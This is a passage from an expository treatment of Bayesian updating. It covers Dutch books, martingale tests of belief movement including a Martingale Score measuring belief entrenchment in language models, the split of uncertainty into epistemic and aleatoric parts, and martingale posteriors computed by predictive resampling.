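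- Before the first flip, he buys a ticket from her for £20. She must pay him £30 if both flips are heads, refund the £20 if the first is tails, and pay nothing otherwise. By her probabilities the ticket is worth 30 × 1/3 + 20 × 1/2 = £20.
- At the same time, he bets her £2 at even money that the first flip will be tails.
- If the first flip is heads, he sells her a ticket for £24 that pays £30 if the second is heads too. At 0.8 she considers this fair.

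If the first flip is tails, he gets his £20 back and wins £2. If it is heads, he loses £2 but makes £4 by buying a ticket for £20 and selling an equivalent one for £24. The two tickets then cancel whatever the second flip does. He gains £2 either way. If she had announced a figure below 2/3, he would have taken the other side of each bet.

The bookmaker has to know in advance what she will do. *The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) recounts van Fraassen's own point that a bettor can escape by announcing no strategy. It treats announced strategies as a feature of well-run laboratories, and proves that a bettor who announces Bayesian conditioning and keeps to it is safe from books of this kind. *The diachronic Bayesian* (2023) points out that Lewis's argument also assumes the forecaster conditions on everything she has learned. In the example, she learns only the result of the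 flip. Real forecasters rarely learn just one proposition from a list drawn up beforehand, so the paper proposes a betting test of changing beliefs that doesn't depend on conditioning.

The bookmaker cannot exploit the parent with the jump rule, even when the observations follow a trend, because the price of each bet already includes that trend.

### Foreseen mistakes

Suppose you had soup for lunch today and are certain of it. A year from now you will have forgotten, and will judge by how often you eat soup, which is one day in ten. Your probability that you had soup today is 1, and you expect it to be 0.1 next year. A bookmaker could sell you a ticket today for £100 that pays £100 if you had soup, then buy it back next year for £10, so you would certainly lose £90. Even so, it would be absurd to start doubting what you had for lunch. The sensible responses are to write it in a diary or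 to refuse to trade next year.

Drink and drugs raise the same problem for Reflection. Someone on the way to a party may think that driving home after four drinks would be dangerous, but also expect to think it safe once she has had them. Her later confidence is no evidence of safety. Goldstein's equality also loses its support here, because she is certain that she will later prefer to drive but shouldn't adopt that preference now. The forecaster who overreacts to news is a milder case, since she has reason to distrust her later reasoning even without drink or drugs.

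Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disorder his mind. In reply, he gave up the Dutch book argument and defended a more general principle that doesn't require opinions to be precise numbers. One looser form requires only that a person's present probability lie within the range of later probabilities they think possible. This helps with vague opinions but not with the soup example, where every later value is near 0.1.

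Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, instead applies reflection to learning and other favourable changes of opinion, and a second, backward-looking principle to forgetting and other unfavourable ones. Roughly, a person who has forgotten something should defer to her earlier self, as she does when she trusts her diary. This seems the right way to treat the counterexamples, but she must still judge beforehand which changes will count as learning, and she can't determine that from the probabilities themselves.

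### Coherent and wrong

A person can meet every condition so far and still forecast badly. Someone convinced that a fair coin has an 0.8 chance of heads will always predict 0.8. These predictions are exchangeable, c.i.d. and not open to a Dutch book, but their mean squared error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for a constant prediction of 0.5. No run of tails will improve them, because the forecaster gave every other bias probability zero at the start.

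Beliefs also don't need to be a martingale to converge to the truth. *Divisible Updating* studies people who in effect keep a set of "shadow" beliefs, update them by Bayes' rule, and hold a distorted version of the result. The distorted beliefs are not a martingale, but they still converge to the truth if the underlying model is correct and the distortion is continuous and leaves beliefs held with certainty unchanged.

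The expectation in the tower property uses the forecaster's own probabilities, which may not match actual frequencies. Suppose a forecaster starts at 0.6 on each of a thousand yes-or-no questions, and half of the answers turn out to be yes. By the time the answers are known, her average probability has fallen to 0.5. She didn't expect the fall, and she may have updated correctly on every piece of evidence, but an observer with her records would find that her beliefs drift downward. A violation in any test on real belief data can therefore come from bad updating or from a bad starting point.

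### How much beliefs should move

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, built a test that needs only a record of someone's changing probability for one event. They measure uncertainty at probability π by π(1 − π), which is largest at one half and zero at certainty. They measure movement by adding up the squares of the changes. If the probability goes from π to π′, then movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

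(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′).

For a martingale, the expected value of π′ is π, so the right side averages to zero. Beliefs should therefore move, on average, exactly as much as uncertainty falls. If the question eventually gets an answer, the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

Their example is a person who watches two fair coin flips and estimates the probability that both will be heads. Her estimate starts at 1/4, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the flips are heads then tails, her estimate moves to 1/2 and then to 0, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. Two heads give the same total. If the first flip is tails, her estimate drops to 0 at once, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement across the four equally likely outcomes is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

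The overreacting forecaster is an example of a violation. Her first move, from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, contributes a squared change of 0.16. If she is right that her 0.9 should be 0.7, learning the answer contributes another 0.25 on average, because she is sometimes badly surprised. The total is 0.41, but it should equal her initial uncertainty of 0.25.

A single record of predictions can be strong evidence of irrationality only if it moves too much. For a Bayesian who starts at one half, the probability that total movement (the sum of squared changes in belief) exceeds 5 is at most one in twenty, and Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to about 2.07. There is no corresponding lower limit. If a politician will lose only by making a gaffe, a sensible observer becomes slightly more confident of a win with each quiet day until the election, and the squares of those small changes add up to almost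 nothing.

With many records the average becomes informative. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts, and divided movement by uncertainty reduction so that a Bayesian would score 1:

| Forecasts | Events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteers on world events, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| Fangraphs algorithm on baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.931 |
| Betfair market prices during sports matches | 286,257 | 1.046 |

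The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Reporting errors are unlikely to explain the excess, since they would need a standard deviation of about 0.13 around a belief of one half. The excess also seems to be a personal trait. Among volunteers who made more than the average number of forecasts, the excess in the first half of a year had a 0.71 correlation with the excess in the second. The betting market's ratio was close to 1, and even closer, at 1.012, once the economists left out very small trades.

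The baseball algorithm moved too little because it looks up how often teams in a similar position went on to win, without using how the game reached that position. It is still well *calibrated*, meaning that when it gives a team a 70% chance, the team wins about 70% of the time. A forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence can also be well calibrated, yet move too much. Suppose a daily signal about a yes-or-no question is right three times in four, and each day she reports 75% or 25% from that day's signal alone. Her 75% forecasts come true 75% of the time. But each reversal adds 0.25 to her movement, which is as much as a Bayesian starting at one half would expect in total. The movement test can detect errors that calibration misses because it compares forecasts with one another instead of with the outcome.

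Because of the factor (2π − 1), the test detects a tendency for beliefs to drift towards one half or away from it. In the simple models that Augenblick and Rabin examine, overreacting to evidence and neglecting what one already knew both produce excess movement, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias produce too little. The factor is zero at one half, so someone who always jumps from 1/2 to 3/4 passes. Someone who ignores part of the evidence altogether also passes. The test rarely detects a wrong starting point either. In simulations with 100 records, it rejected a good updater who began at 0.6 instead of 0.5 only 6% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate, while a simple test for drift did so 52% of the time.

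Opposite errors can also cancel in the average. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. The ratio could therefore be near 1 even if people make many errors of both kinds.

### The Martingale Score

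He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the fixed-event condition into a measure for language models. They take many questions, record a belief b before a piece of reasoning and the change Δb after it, and fit the line

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error.

The score is the slope β₁. If beliefs are a martingale, the present belief can't predict the change, and the slope is zero apart from sampling error. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. With a score of 0.1, the gap between a belief of 0.8 and a belief of 0.3 widens by 0.05 on average in one step of reasoning.

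The experiments covered six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The questions came from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on papers submitted to a machine learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were told to question their first opinion, told to argue only for it, or given no special instructions.

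For step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations had a positive score. The averages were 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. Asking for critical thinking made little difference, with an average of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instruction. All three negative scores came from paper decisions under the instruction to argue for the first opinion, which is odd, since that instruction ought to produce the most entrenchment. Debate on forecasting questions showed no clear entrenchment. Twelve of those 18 scores were negative, and none differed significantly from zero.

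The sign is the opposite of what Augenblick and Rabin found in people. Their volunteers tended to drift back towards one half, while the models' reasoning mostly carried beliefs away from the middle. But the volunteers were responding to news over months, whereas the models received no outside evidence and were responding only to their own arguments. An ideal Bayesian would already have worked out the consequences of those arguments, so its beliefs wouldn't move. For a reasoner with limited time, thinking can count as a kind of learning, and the same principle applies. If more thought will predictably raise a belief, the belief should be higher now.

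The method of measurement complicates the result. He and colleagues had a second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assign a probability to each step, instead of using the models' own stated probabilities. They told this judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, so the score describes how the argument changes a reader's beliefs. The judge also received all the steps at once. If its early figures leaned even slightly towards the conclusion it could already see, that alone would produce a positive slope. The judges agreed fairly well with one another, though this doesn't rule out a bias they share. DeepSeek V3's figures had a correlation of 0.78 with GPT-4o's over thousands of problems, and two human raters, on about 20 problems each, had correlations of 0.88 and 0.72.

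A poor starting point can also produce a positive score. If a model begins too close to 50% and then reasons well, its higher beliefs will tend to rise and its lower ones to fall. Calling this entrenchment would be misleading, because the error is in the initial estimates. Nor does a zero score establish that beliefs are a martingale, since a model that raised every belief by 0.1 would have a slope of zero.

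He and colleagues checked the score against accuracy on forecasting questions, using the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast. Combinations of model, prompt and method with Martingale Scores further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly better than always answering 50%, and a score of 0.04 to forecasts slightly worse. They describe the link as causal, but their evidence is a correlation across these combinations, and they did not establish the link for paper decisions. It is reasonable to treat a high score as a warning about a model's reasoning, but a low score gives little reason to trust its answers.

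Random error in the recorded beliefs distorts both tests. If a belief is recorded too high by chance, the next change will probably look like a fall, so the error lowers the Martingale Score. It also makes beliefs appear to move more than they do, which inflates Augenblick and Rabin's measure. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies both tests to language-model agents and corrects for the error. To estimate the slope, it uses the belief from one step earlier in place of the current one, because the earlier belief was recorded with a different error.

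All these tests follow one question at a time, so none of them examines the c.i.d. property. Testing that property requires a sequence of different observations, such as simulated data that a model has to continue. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) cites violations of the property on such sequences as one reason to doubt that language models update as Bayesians. A model could violate the property on sequences and still revise its answer to a single question without predictable drift.

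## How convergence separates the two kinds of uncertainty

A forecaster who follows one yes-or-no question usually learns the answer, and her probability ends at 0 or 1. The predictions for a c.i.d. sequence also converge, but their limit can be any value from 0 to 1. After seven heads in ten flips, the urn rule's prediction of two thirds might drift to 0.55 over the next million flips, or to 0.8. More flips would reveal the limit, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. Each flip is still uncertain after the prediction has converged, and this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

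### Why the predictions settle

Joseph Doob proved that bounded martingales converge, using an argument that imagines a trader buying and selling a share whose price always equals the current prediction. The trader buys whenever the price is 0.6 or lower, sells when it reaches 0.7, and then repeats. Because the price is a martingale, this strategy neither makes nor loses money on average. Each completed round earns at least 0.1, and the only possible loss is on a share the trader still holds at the end, which cost at most 0.6. The average number of completed rounds therefore can't exceed six, however long the trading continues, so the price can't keep climbing from 0.6 to 0.7 forever. The same is true of any other two levels, so the price must converge.

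Call the limit p_∞. Before the future flips arrive it is a random quantity, and its expected value is the current prediction:

E[p_∞ | X₁, …, Xₙ] = pₙ.

The martingale condition makes pₙ the expected value of every later prediction. Since all the predictions lie between 0 and 1, pₙ is also the expected value of their limit. Berti and colleagues proved this in 2004 for c.i.d. observations of any kind. For heights or survey answers, the probability of each set of values has its own limit, and together these limits form the limiting distribution.

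*Weak convergence of predictive distributions* (Leisen, Pratelli and Rigo, 2025) shows that predictions can also converge under several conditions weaker than the c.i.d. property. But convergence alone doesn't make a prediction an average over the possible final values. The jump rule's predictions converge to 0.9 in every run, so its limit has no spread, even though its first prediction is 0.5.

Asymptotic exchangeability does not guarantee that predictions converge either. *Some cautionary tales about Bayesian predictive inference* (Dreassi, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which each observation is a moving centre plus fresh noise. For the nth observation, the centre is the sum of n independent random steps divided by √n. Late in the sequence, the centre hardly moves over a short stretch, so ten consecutive observations look like independent draws around a common value.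 Over longer stretches the centre keeps drifting, so neither the predictions nor the running average converges, and there is no final value to be uncertain about.

### When the rule is Bayesian

A theorem Doob published in 1949 gives the limit for a Bayesian rule. Suppose θ is drawn from the prior, observations are then drawn independently from a distribution that depends on θ, and different values of θ give different distributions. Then, with probability one, the posterior mean of θ converges to the value that was drawn, and the posterior concentrates around it.

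Doob only outlined a proof. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, supplies a full one, which has two main steps:

- The posterior mean of θ is a martingale, because it is the expected value of a fixed quantity given more and more data. It converges to the expected value of θ given the whole infinite sequence.
- The whole infinite sequence reveals θ. The long-run frequency of each set of values gives its probability, these probabilities determine the distribution, and only one θ has that distribution. So the expected value of θ given the whole sequence is θ itself.

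Most of Miller's work fills a technical gap in the second step by showing that the map from infinite sequences to θ is regular enough to have expectations.

The theorem recovers the ordinary posterior. For a coin, the Bayesian prediction is the posterior mean of θ, so p_∞ = θ. After seven heads in ten flips, the posterior becomes the prior for the remaining flips, and the theorem applies to them. The distribution of p_∞ given the data is therefore the posterior of θ, which is proportional to θ⁷(1 − θ)³. Fong and colleagues describe two equivalent ways to draw from a posterior. One is to draw θ directly. The other is to draw all the missing observations from the predictive rule, one after another, and then compute the posterior mean, treating those draws as real data. They conclude that a Bayesian is uncertain about θ only because the rest of the data is missing. The second method also works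 for a c.i.d. rule that has no θ, and a statistician can approximate it by simulating a large but finite number of future observations.

The guarantee of convergence to the truth covers only a set of values to which the prior gives probability one, so the set depends on the prior. If the prior puts all its weight on 0.8, the theorem is true but useless, since it guarantees convergence only for a coin whose bias is 0.8. Miller thinks critics make too much of this well-known weakness. For a model with finitely many parameters, a statistician can choose a prior density that is positive everywhere, and the exceptions, the values for which convergence may fail, then have total volume zero. He grants that the theorem can't establish whether any particular value is among the exceptions. David Freedman showed in 1963 that when θ is an entire unknown distribution, the exceptions can form a very large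 set even under a prior that looks sensible.

### Splitting the variance

Code heads as 1 and tails as 0. If the current prediction is p, the variance of the next flip is p(1 − p). Since p is the expected value of p_∞, a line of algebra splits this variance in two:

p(1 − p) = Var(p_∞) + E[p_∞(1 − p_∞)].

If p is the current prediction and p_∞ is the value it settles on, the variance of a flip is p(1 − p) = Var(p_∞) + E[p_∞(1 − p_∞)]. The first term is the epistemic variance, the spread of the possible final predictions. The second is the aleatoric variance, the variance a flip would have if the final prediction were known, averaged over the possible final predictions. The equation can be checked by replacing the last term with p − E[p_∞²], and then E[p_∞²] with Var(p_∞) + p².

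For the urn after seven heads in ten flips, E[p_∞²] is (8 × 9)/(12 × 13), or 0.4615. This gives

| | Variance |
|---|---|
| Total, (2/3)(1/3) | 0.2222 |
| Epistemic | 0.0171 |
| Aleatoric | 0.2051 |

So only one thirteenth of the variance is epistemic. That share corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13 around two thirds, so after ten flips the coin could still plausibly be fair. Under the urn rule, the epistemic share after n flips is 1/(n + 3), which is one third before any data and about one per cent after a hundred flips.

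The split also works for measurements. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses observations that follow a bell curve with unknown mean and known noise variance τ². If the posterior variance of the mean is σ², the next observation has variance σ² + τ². The average of a very long run of future observations has variance σ², because the noise averages out. With a noise variance of 1, a prior variance of 1 for the mean and ten observations, σ² is 1/11. The next observation then has a variance of about 1.09, of which 1 comes from noise.

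Information theory offers a second way to divide the same uncertainty. The *entropy* of a coin flip with probability p is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Under exchangeability, the split becomes

H(p) = E[H(p_∞)] + I,

where I is the *mutual information* between the next flip and the limit. For the running example, 0.918 bits divides into 0.861 aleatoric and 0.057 epistemic.

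*Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) gives two interpretations of mutual information. The first is how much the next observation would reduce the forecaster's uncertainty about θ, on average. The second is how much predictions made with different values of θ, drawn from the posterior, differ from their consensus. The first interpretation is useful for choosing the next experiment, and the second for flagging inputs unlike the data seen so far, where the predictions tend to disagree.

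### The sum of future revisions

Epistemic variance is also the amount by which the predictions should be expected to move. Write Δₙ = pₙ₊₁ − pₙ for the next revision, Δₙ₊₁ for the one after it, and so on. The distance from today's prediction to the limit is the sum of all of them. Squaring that sum produces the square of each revision, together with products of different revisions, such as ΔₙΔₙ₊₅. When the later revision in such a product is about to happen, the earlier one is already known, and the martingale condition gives the later one an expected value of zero. Every product of different revisions therefore averages to zero, which leaves

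Var(p_∞ | data) = E[Δₙ²] + E[Δₙ₊₁²] + E[Δₙ₊₂²] + …

In the example, a head on the eleventh flip would raise the prediction by 0.0256 and a tail would lower it by 0.0513. The expected squared revision is 0.0013, one thirteenth of the epistemic variance. Ten more flips would remove 45% of the epistemic variance on average, and ninety more instead of ten would remove 88%. A forecaster can calculate these figures before flipping again and use them to decide whether more flips are worth making.

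A particular flip can still increase the epistemic variance, which has to fall only on average over the next outcome. After nine heads in a row, the urn rule's epistemic variance is 0.0069. A tail on the tenth flip would raise it to 0.0107, because the surprising result would make a wider range of biases plausible again.

Augenblick and Rabin's test also equates expected movement with the expected fall in uncertainty, but there uncertainty falls to zero once the answer is known. For the urn, uncertainty falls only from 0.2222 to 0.2051, and expected movement equals the difference.

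The cancellation of products is also useful in proofs. *Asymptotics for parametric martingale posteriors* (2024) uses it to split the expected squared distance between the limit and the true parameter value into the variance of the limit and the squared error of the current estimate. The paper then shows that the uncertainty concentrates on the true value if both shrink to zero.

Under many rules the revisions shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, and the sum of 1/m² over all m from n onwards is about 1/n. Fortini and Petrone prove that, under conditions of this kind, the limit is approximately normal around the current prediction when n is large, with variance U/n, where U is the long-run value of n² times the expected squared revision. For the urn at ten flips, estimating U from the next revision gives a variance of 0.0131, a poor estimate of the exact value, 0.0171. At a thousand flips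 the error is 0.3%.

### What one prediction leaves out

Mittal and colleagues compare two coins. Coin A is known to be fair. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. For each coin, the next toss has a 50% chance of heads and a variance of 0.25. All of this variance is aleatoric for coin A and epistemic for coin B, because a single toss of coin B would reveal whether it has two heads or two tails.

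The difference affects what a person should do. Suppose someone has ten tosses, may choose a coin for each, and wants as many heads as possible. Using coin A throughout gives five heads on average. Tossing coin B first gives 7.25, because if it lands heads it always will, so the player keeps using it, and if it lands tails the player switches to coin A for the other nine tosses. A player who considers only the next toss would have no reason to prefer either coin.

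*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that predicts a 50% chance of heads for many coins. The coins may all be fair, or half may favor heads and half favor tails by the same amount, with the model unable to tell which are which. In both cases heads come up half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated. More data of the same kind won't distinguish the two cases if each prediction is about a different coin. The paper describes the same ambiguity in language models. When asked for a particular digit of π, a model might give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because there are many other ways to phrase a correct reply.

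A second observation of the same coin resolves the ambiguity about variance, provided the flips are exchangeable. Given θ, the next two flips are independent, so the probability of two heads is E[θ²]. Subtracting the square of the prediction gives the variance of θ:

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = (8/12)(9/13) − (8/12)² = 0.0171.

This is the epistemic variance from before, calculated from only two predictions. It can also be written as p(p_H − p), where p_H is the prediction after one more head. For coin A, a head doesn't change the prediction, so the result is 0. For coin B, a head raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1, so the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

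Johnson and colleagues arrive at the same expression and explain it by analogy with a student who copies. A student who knows the answer gains nothing by looking at someone else's answer, so how much a student improves after looking measures what they didn't know. To measure this in models, they train them on pairs of answers to the same question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the idea to numerical predictions, using the predicted correlation between two answers. Most datasets have only one answer per question, and both papers stress that such data can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty without further assumptions about how the data arose.

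A pair of predictions gives only the variance of the limit. The probability of three heads in a row is E[θ³], which helps show whether the distribution is lopsided, and each extra flip gives the average of the next power of θ. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* makes the general point that complete simulated sequences determine the distribution of the limit, but one-step predictions do not.

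### The same prediction with three different spreads

The c.i.d. property fixes the mean of the limit, but it says almost nothing about the spread. Take three rules that all give heads a probability of 2/3 now. One keeps that prediction for ever, as for the certified coin. The others are the urn rule after ten flips and the recency-weighted rule, here with q = 0.9. All three have the same form:

pₘ₊₁ = pₘ + wₘ(Xₘ₊₁ − pₘ),

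where wₘ is the weight on the new flip. It is 0 for the constant rule, 1/(m + 3) for the urn and 1 − q for the recency-weighted rule. The expected squared revision is wₘ² pₘ(1 − pₘ), so each flip is expected to multiply p(1 − p) by 1 − wₘ². What remains after all the multiplications is the aleatoric variance.

| | Constant | Urn | Recency-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the next flip | 0 | 0.077 | 0.1 |
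| Epistemic variance | 0 | 0.0171 | 0.2222 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.2222 | 0.2051 | 0 |
| Result of the pair formula | 0 | 0.0171 | 0.0222 |

For the urn, the factors are 1 − 1/13², 1 − 1/14² and so on, and their product is 12/13. For the recency-weighted rule, every factor is 0.99, so the product falls to zero and the predictions must converge to 0 or 1, with probability 2/3 of converging to 1. In 2021, Berti and colleagues proved more generally that, for a class of rules with this kind of update, the limit puts all its probability on a single outcome if the squares of the weights sum to infinity and the weights stay below some fixed number less than 1. Other choices of weights can produce any epistemic variance from 0 to 0.2222.

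The urn and the recency-weighted rule give the next flip similar weights, 0.077 and 0.1, but their epistemic variances differ by a factor of thirteen because only the urn's weights keep shrinking. Inspecting the next few predictions would not reveal this difference, since epistemic variance depends on how a rule would behave after thousands more observations, which may never be collected.

The pair formula fails for the recency-weighted rule, giving 0.0222 when the true variance of the limit is ten times larger. In any c.i.d. sequence, the formula gives the covariance between the next flip and the limit. Under exchangeability, this equals the variance of the limit because every flip is a draw from the limiting distribution. Under the recency-weighted rule, the next flip is only loosely related to the limit. Someone who knew that the predictions would end at 1 should still give the next flip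 only a 0.7 chance of heads.

A more distant pair of flips gives a better estimate. Berti and colleagues' 2004 paper implies that, for any c.i.d. sequence, the covariance of two neighbouring flips approaches the epistemic variance as the pair moves into the future. For the recency-weighted rule, the covariance reaches 0.149 after another hundred flips. But to calculate it, a forecaster would have to average over all the possible outcomes of the flips in between, so the shortcut would no longer be convenient.

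This also makes it awkward to call the whole 0.2222 epistemic. The label is right for flips far ahead, whose results more data would make predictable, but it is misleading for the next flip. The entropy split has the same problem. For this rule, the drop from H(2/3) to the average entropy of the limit is 0.918 bits, while the next flip would give only 0.007 bits of information about the limit. Under exchangeability the two quantities are equal, because both are the mutual information. Dreassi and colleagues warn against treating a c.i.d. sequence as if it were its exchangeable limit. In this example, every flip in the limit sequence has the same result, but the actual sequence will probably contain many flips of each result.

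Another trap is a prediction rule that looks harmless but is absurd when applied from the first flip. Suppose a forecaster uses the observed share of heads as the probability of heads, so seven heads in ten flips give 0.7. From there on, the rule is c.i.d. with an epistemic variance of 0.0191, close to the urn's, and for long records its predictions are almost the same as the urn's. But if the rule is applied from the start, a single head makes the share 100%, and the rule then predicts heads with certainty for ever. Under the rule's own probabilities, all flips give the same result, so a record of seven heads in ten has probability zero.

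Dreassi and colleagues trace the confusion to two uses of a forecast. A statistician may reasonably assume that the data come from some unknown distribution and use the observed share to estimate it, which doesn't imply any prior. Or the statistician may let the rule define the probabilities of the data, in which case the rule has to make sense from the start. The variance of the limit belongs to the second use, so computing it from a rule justified only as an estimator requires a separate argument.

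### Objections to the two measures

Epistemic variance and mutual information can rank the uncertainty of two coins in opposite orders. Suppose one coin has a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, and another has a bias of 0 or 0.1, with equal probability in each case. The epistemic variance is 0.01 for the first coin and 0.0025 for the second, while the mutual information is 0.029 bits for the first and 0.052 bits for the second. Both measures are valid, but they use different penalties for prediction errors. Epistemic variance is the expected reduction in squared error from learning θ. Mutual information is the expected reduction in a logarithmic penalty, which weights confident mistakes near 0 and 1 much more heavily, so an insurer worried about rare events might prefer it. Measuring uncertainty therefore requires choosing a penalty, and the martingale property does not determine which one to use.

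For measurements, variance has a worse problem because it can miss epistemic uncertainty entirely. Suppose an instrument's errors are known to average zero, but their standard deviation is either 1 or 3 with equal probability. The total variance is 5. The expected measurement is zero in both cases, so all 5 counts as aleatoric and none as epistemic, even though a few dozen readings would almost certainly reveal which standard deviation is correct. Mutual information does detect this kind of ignorance, and so does the variance split if the forecaster applies it to an event whose probability depends on the standard deviation, such as the error being larger than 2.

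The aleatoric figure is itself uncertain. After seven heads in ten flips it is 0.2051, but the correct figure is 0.25 if the coin is fair and 0.09 if its bias is 0.9. Jayasekera and colleagues therefore call their version a Bayesian estimator of aleatoric uncertainty, which converges to the true value if the posterior concentrates on the true θ. With little data, a high aleatoric figure may just reflect poor knowledge of the noise, so further observations may still be useful.

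The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what each observation in the data sequence records. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* discusses a trial of a headache drug in which half the patients have reported their results. Results from the other half would reduce the epistemic uncertainty about how well the drug works. They would not remove the variation between patients, but a genetic test might, if it predicted who responds. Uncertainty that is aleatoric when the data include only outcomes can therefore become partly epistemic when they also include genes. I don't think this invalidates the distinction, but "irreducible" is too strong a word for the aleatoric part.

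The most serious objection is that both measures describe the spread of a rule's own possible futures, which can be tiny even when its predictions are far from the truth. The person who is certain that a fair coin has a 0.8 chance of heads, for example, has an epistemic variance of zero. Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the problem by giving several standard methods a large training set for a yes-or-no task where the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. An ensemble, which compares separately trained networks, and a Gaussian process classifier, which is a Bayesian model of smooth curves, both assigned low uncertainty to a region where their predictions were wrong. A third method, which trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities, assigned high uncertainty to a region where it fitted well.

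Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter standard, *second-order calibration*. Among cases that a model can't tell apart, the variance it reports should equal the average squared gap between its prediction and the true probabilities. A c.i.d. rule can fail this standard badly, as the forecaster who is certain of 0.8 does. Johnson and colleagues prove that a model meets the standard if its predictions for pairs of independent answers to the same question are calibrated in the ordinary sense. Someone with enough paired answers can check this.

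## Predictive resampling and the martingale posterior

For the urn, a formula gives the distribution of the final prediction. Most predictive rules have no such formula, but a computer can run a rule forward many times and record the final prediction each time. Fong and colleagues call this procedure *predictive resampling* and the resulting distribution the *martingale posterior*. It generalises the usual posterior to rules that have no prior or likelihood.

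Their argument takes the idea that a Bayesian is uncertain only because data are missing and extends it to such rules. Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of patients a drug would help, and ten patients have tried it. If every patient had tried it, the hospital could count the successes. A statistician can instead fill in the missing results with draws from a predictive rule, compute the share, and repeat with new draws. The spread of the computed shares represents the hospital's uncertainty.

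The idea that a complete set of observations would determine the answer is much older. Draper and Guo (2023), in *Contribution to the discussion of "Martingale posterior distributions"*, trace it to a 1922 paper by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

### The algorithm

The statistician starts with n real observations and a predictive rule, and chooses a large number N. The computer then does the following:

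1. Draw observation n + 1 from the current predictive distribution.
2. Add the draw to the data as if it were real, and update the rule.
3. Repeat until there are N observations, counting both real and simulated ones.
4. Compute the quantity of interest and record it.
5. Return to the n real observations and start a new run.

After seven heads in ten flips of the coin, the urn rule gives the next flip an 8/12 probability of heads. The first simulated flip changes this prediction to 9/13 if it lands heads or 8/13 if it lands tails, and the computer draws the second flip from the new prediction. Every run starts from the same ten real flips, but one might end with 61% heads and another with 78%.

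The update in step 2 lets early simulated flips influence later ones, so different runs settle at different shares of heads. Without it, every run would flip a coin with a fixed bias of 2/3, and all long runs would end near 2/3 heads.

The quantity in step 4 need not be a parameter of the rule. Fong and colleagues define it with a *loss function* ℓ(θ, y), which is a penalty for choosing the number θ when an observation turns out to be y. For a population with distribution F, the quantity of interest is the θ that minimises the average penalty,

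∫ ℓ(θ, y) dF(y).

Squared error gives the mean, and absolute error gives the median. If f_θ is a family of distributions, such as bell curves, the penalty −log f_θ(y) gives the member of the family that fits the population best. Unlike a conventional posterior, this definition does not assume that one member of the family is exactly right.

Holmes (2025), in *From General Bayesian updating to Martingale Posteriors and back again*, considers someone who wants to know the median height of a group of children. A conventional Bayesian would model the whole distribution of heights, put a prior on the model's parameters, and derive the median from the parameters. The martingale posterior avoids the prior but still needs a rule for predicting heights. Holmes concedes that building this rule can be wasteful when only the median matters, and that a poor rule can distort the answer.

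### Conditions on the rule

Fong and colleagues set two conditions. Write Pₙ(y) for the probability that the next observation is at most y.

- *Existence*: with probability one, the predictive distributions converge to a limiting distribution P_∞.
- *Unbiasedness*: the limit averages to the current prediction, so E[P_∞(y) | y₁, …, yₙ] = Pₙ(y).

The second condition is needed because Pₙ should already contain everything the statistician has learned. Simulated data contain no new information, so they should add spread around Pₙ without shifting it. The jump rule meets the first condition but fails the second, because it starts at 0.5 and always ends at 0.9.

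A rule meets both conditions if the simulated observations are c.i.d. given the real ones. *TabMGP* (2025), which applies the method to a pretrained neural network, notes that being c.i.d. is sufficient but not necessary for a limit to exist, and calls the name "martingale posterior" somewhat of a misnomer.

A rule can meet both conditions and still give an unreasonable answer. The recency-weighted rule meets both, but its predictions always end at 0 or 1, so its martingale posterior gives zero probability to every bias in between, even after many heads and many tails. Anyone who believes the coin has a fixed bias should reject this rule, but on grounds other than these two conditions.

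### An example with a known answer

Fong and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a case where Bayes' rule gives the posterior exactly. The measurements follow a bell curve with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. After n measurements, the posterior mean is their sum divided by n + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). Ten measurements generated with θ = 2 gave a posterior mean of 1.84 and a variance of 1/11, or a standard deviation of about 0.30.

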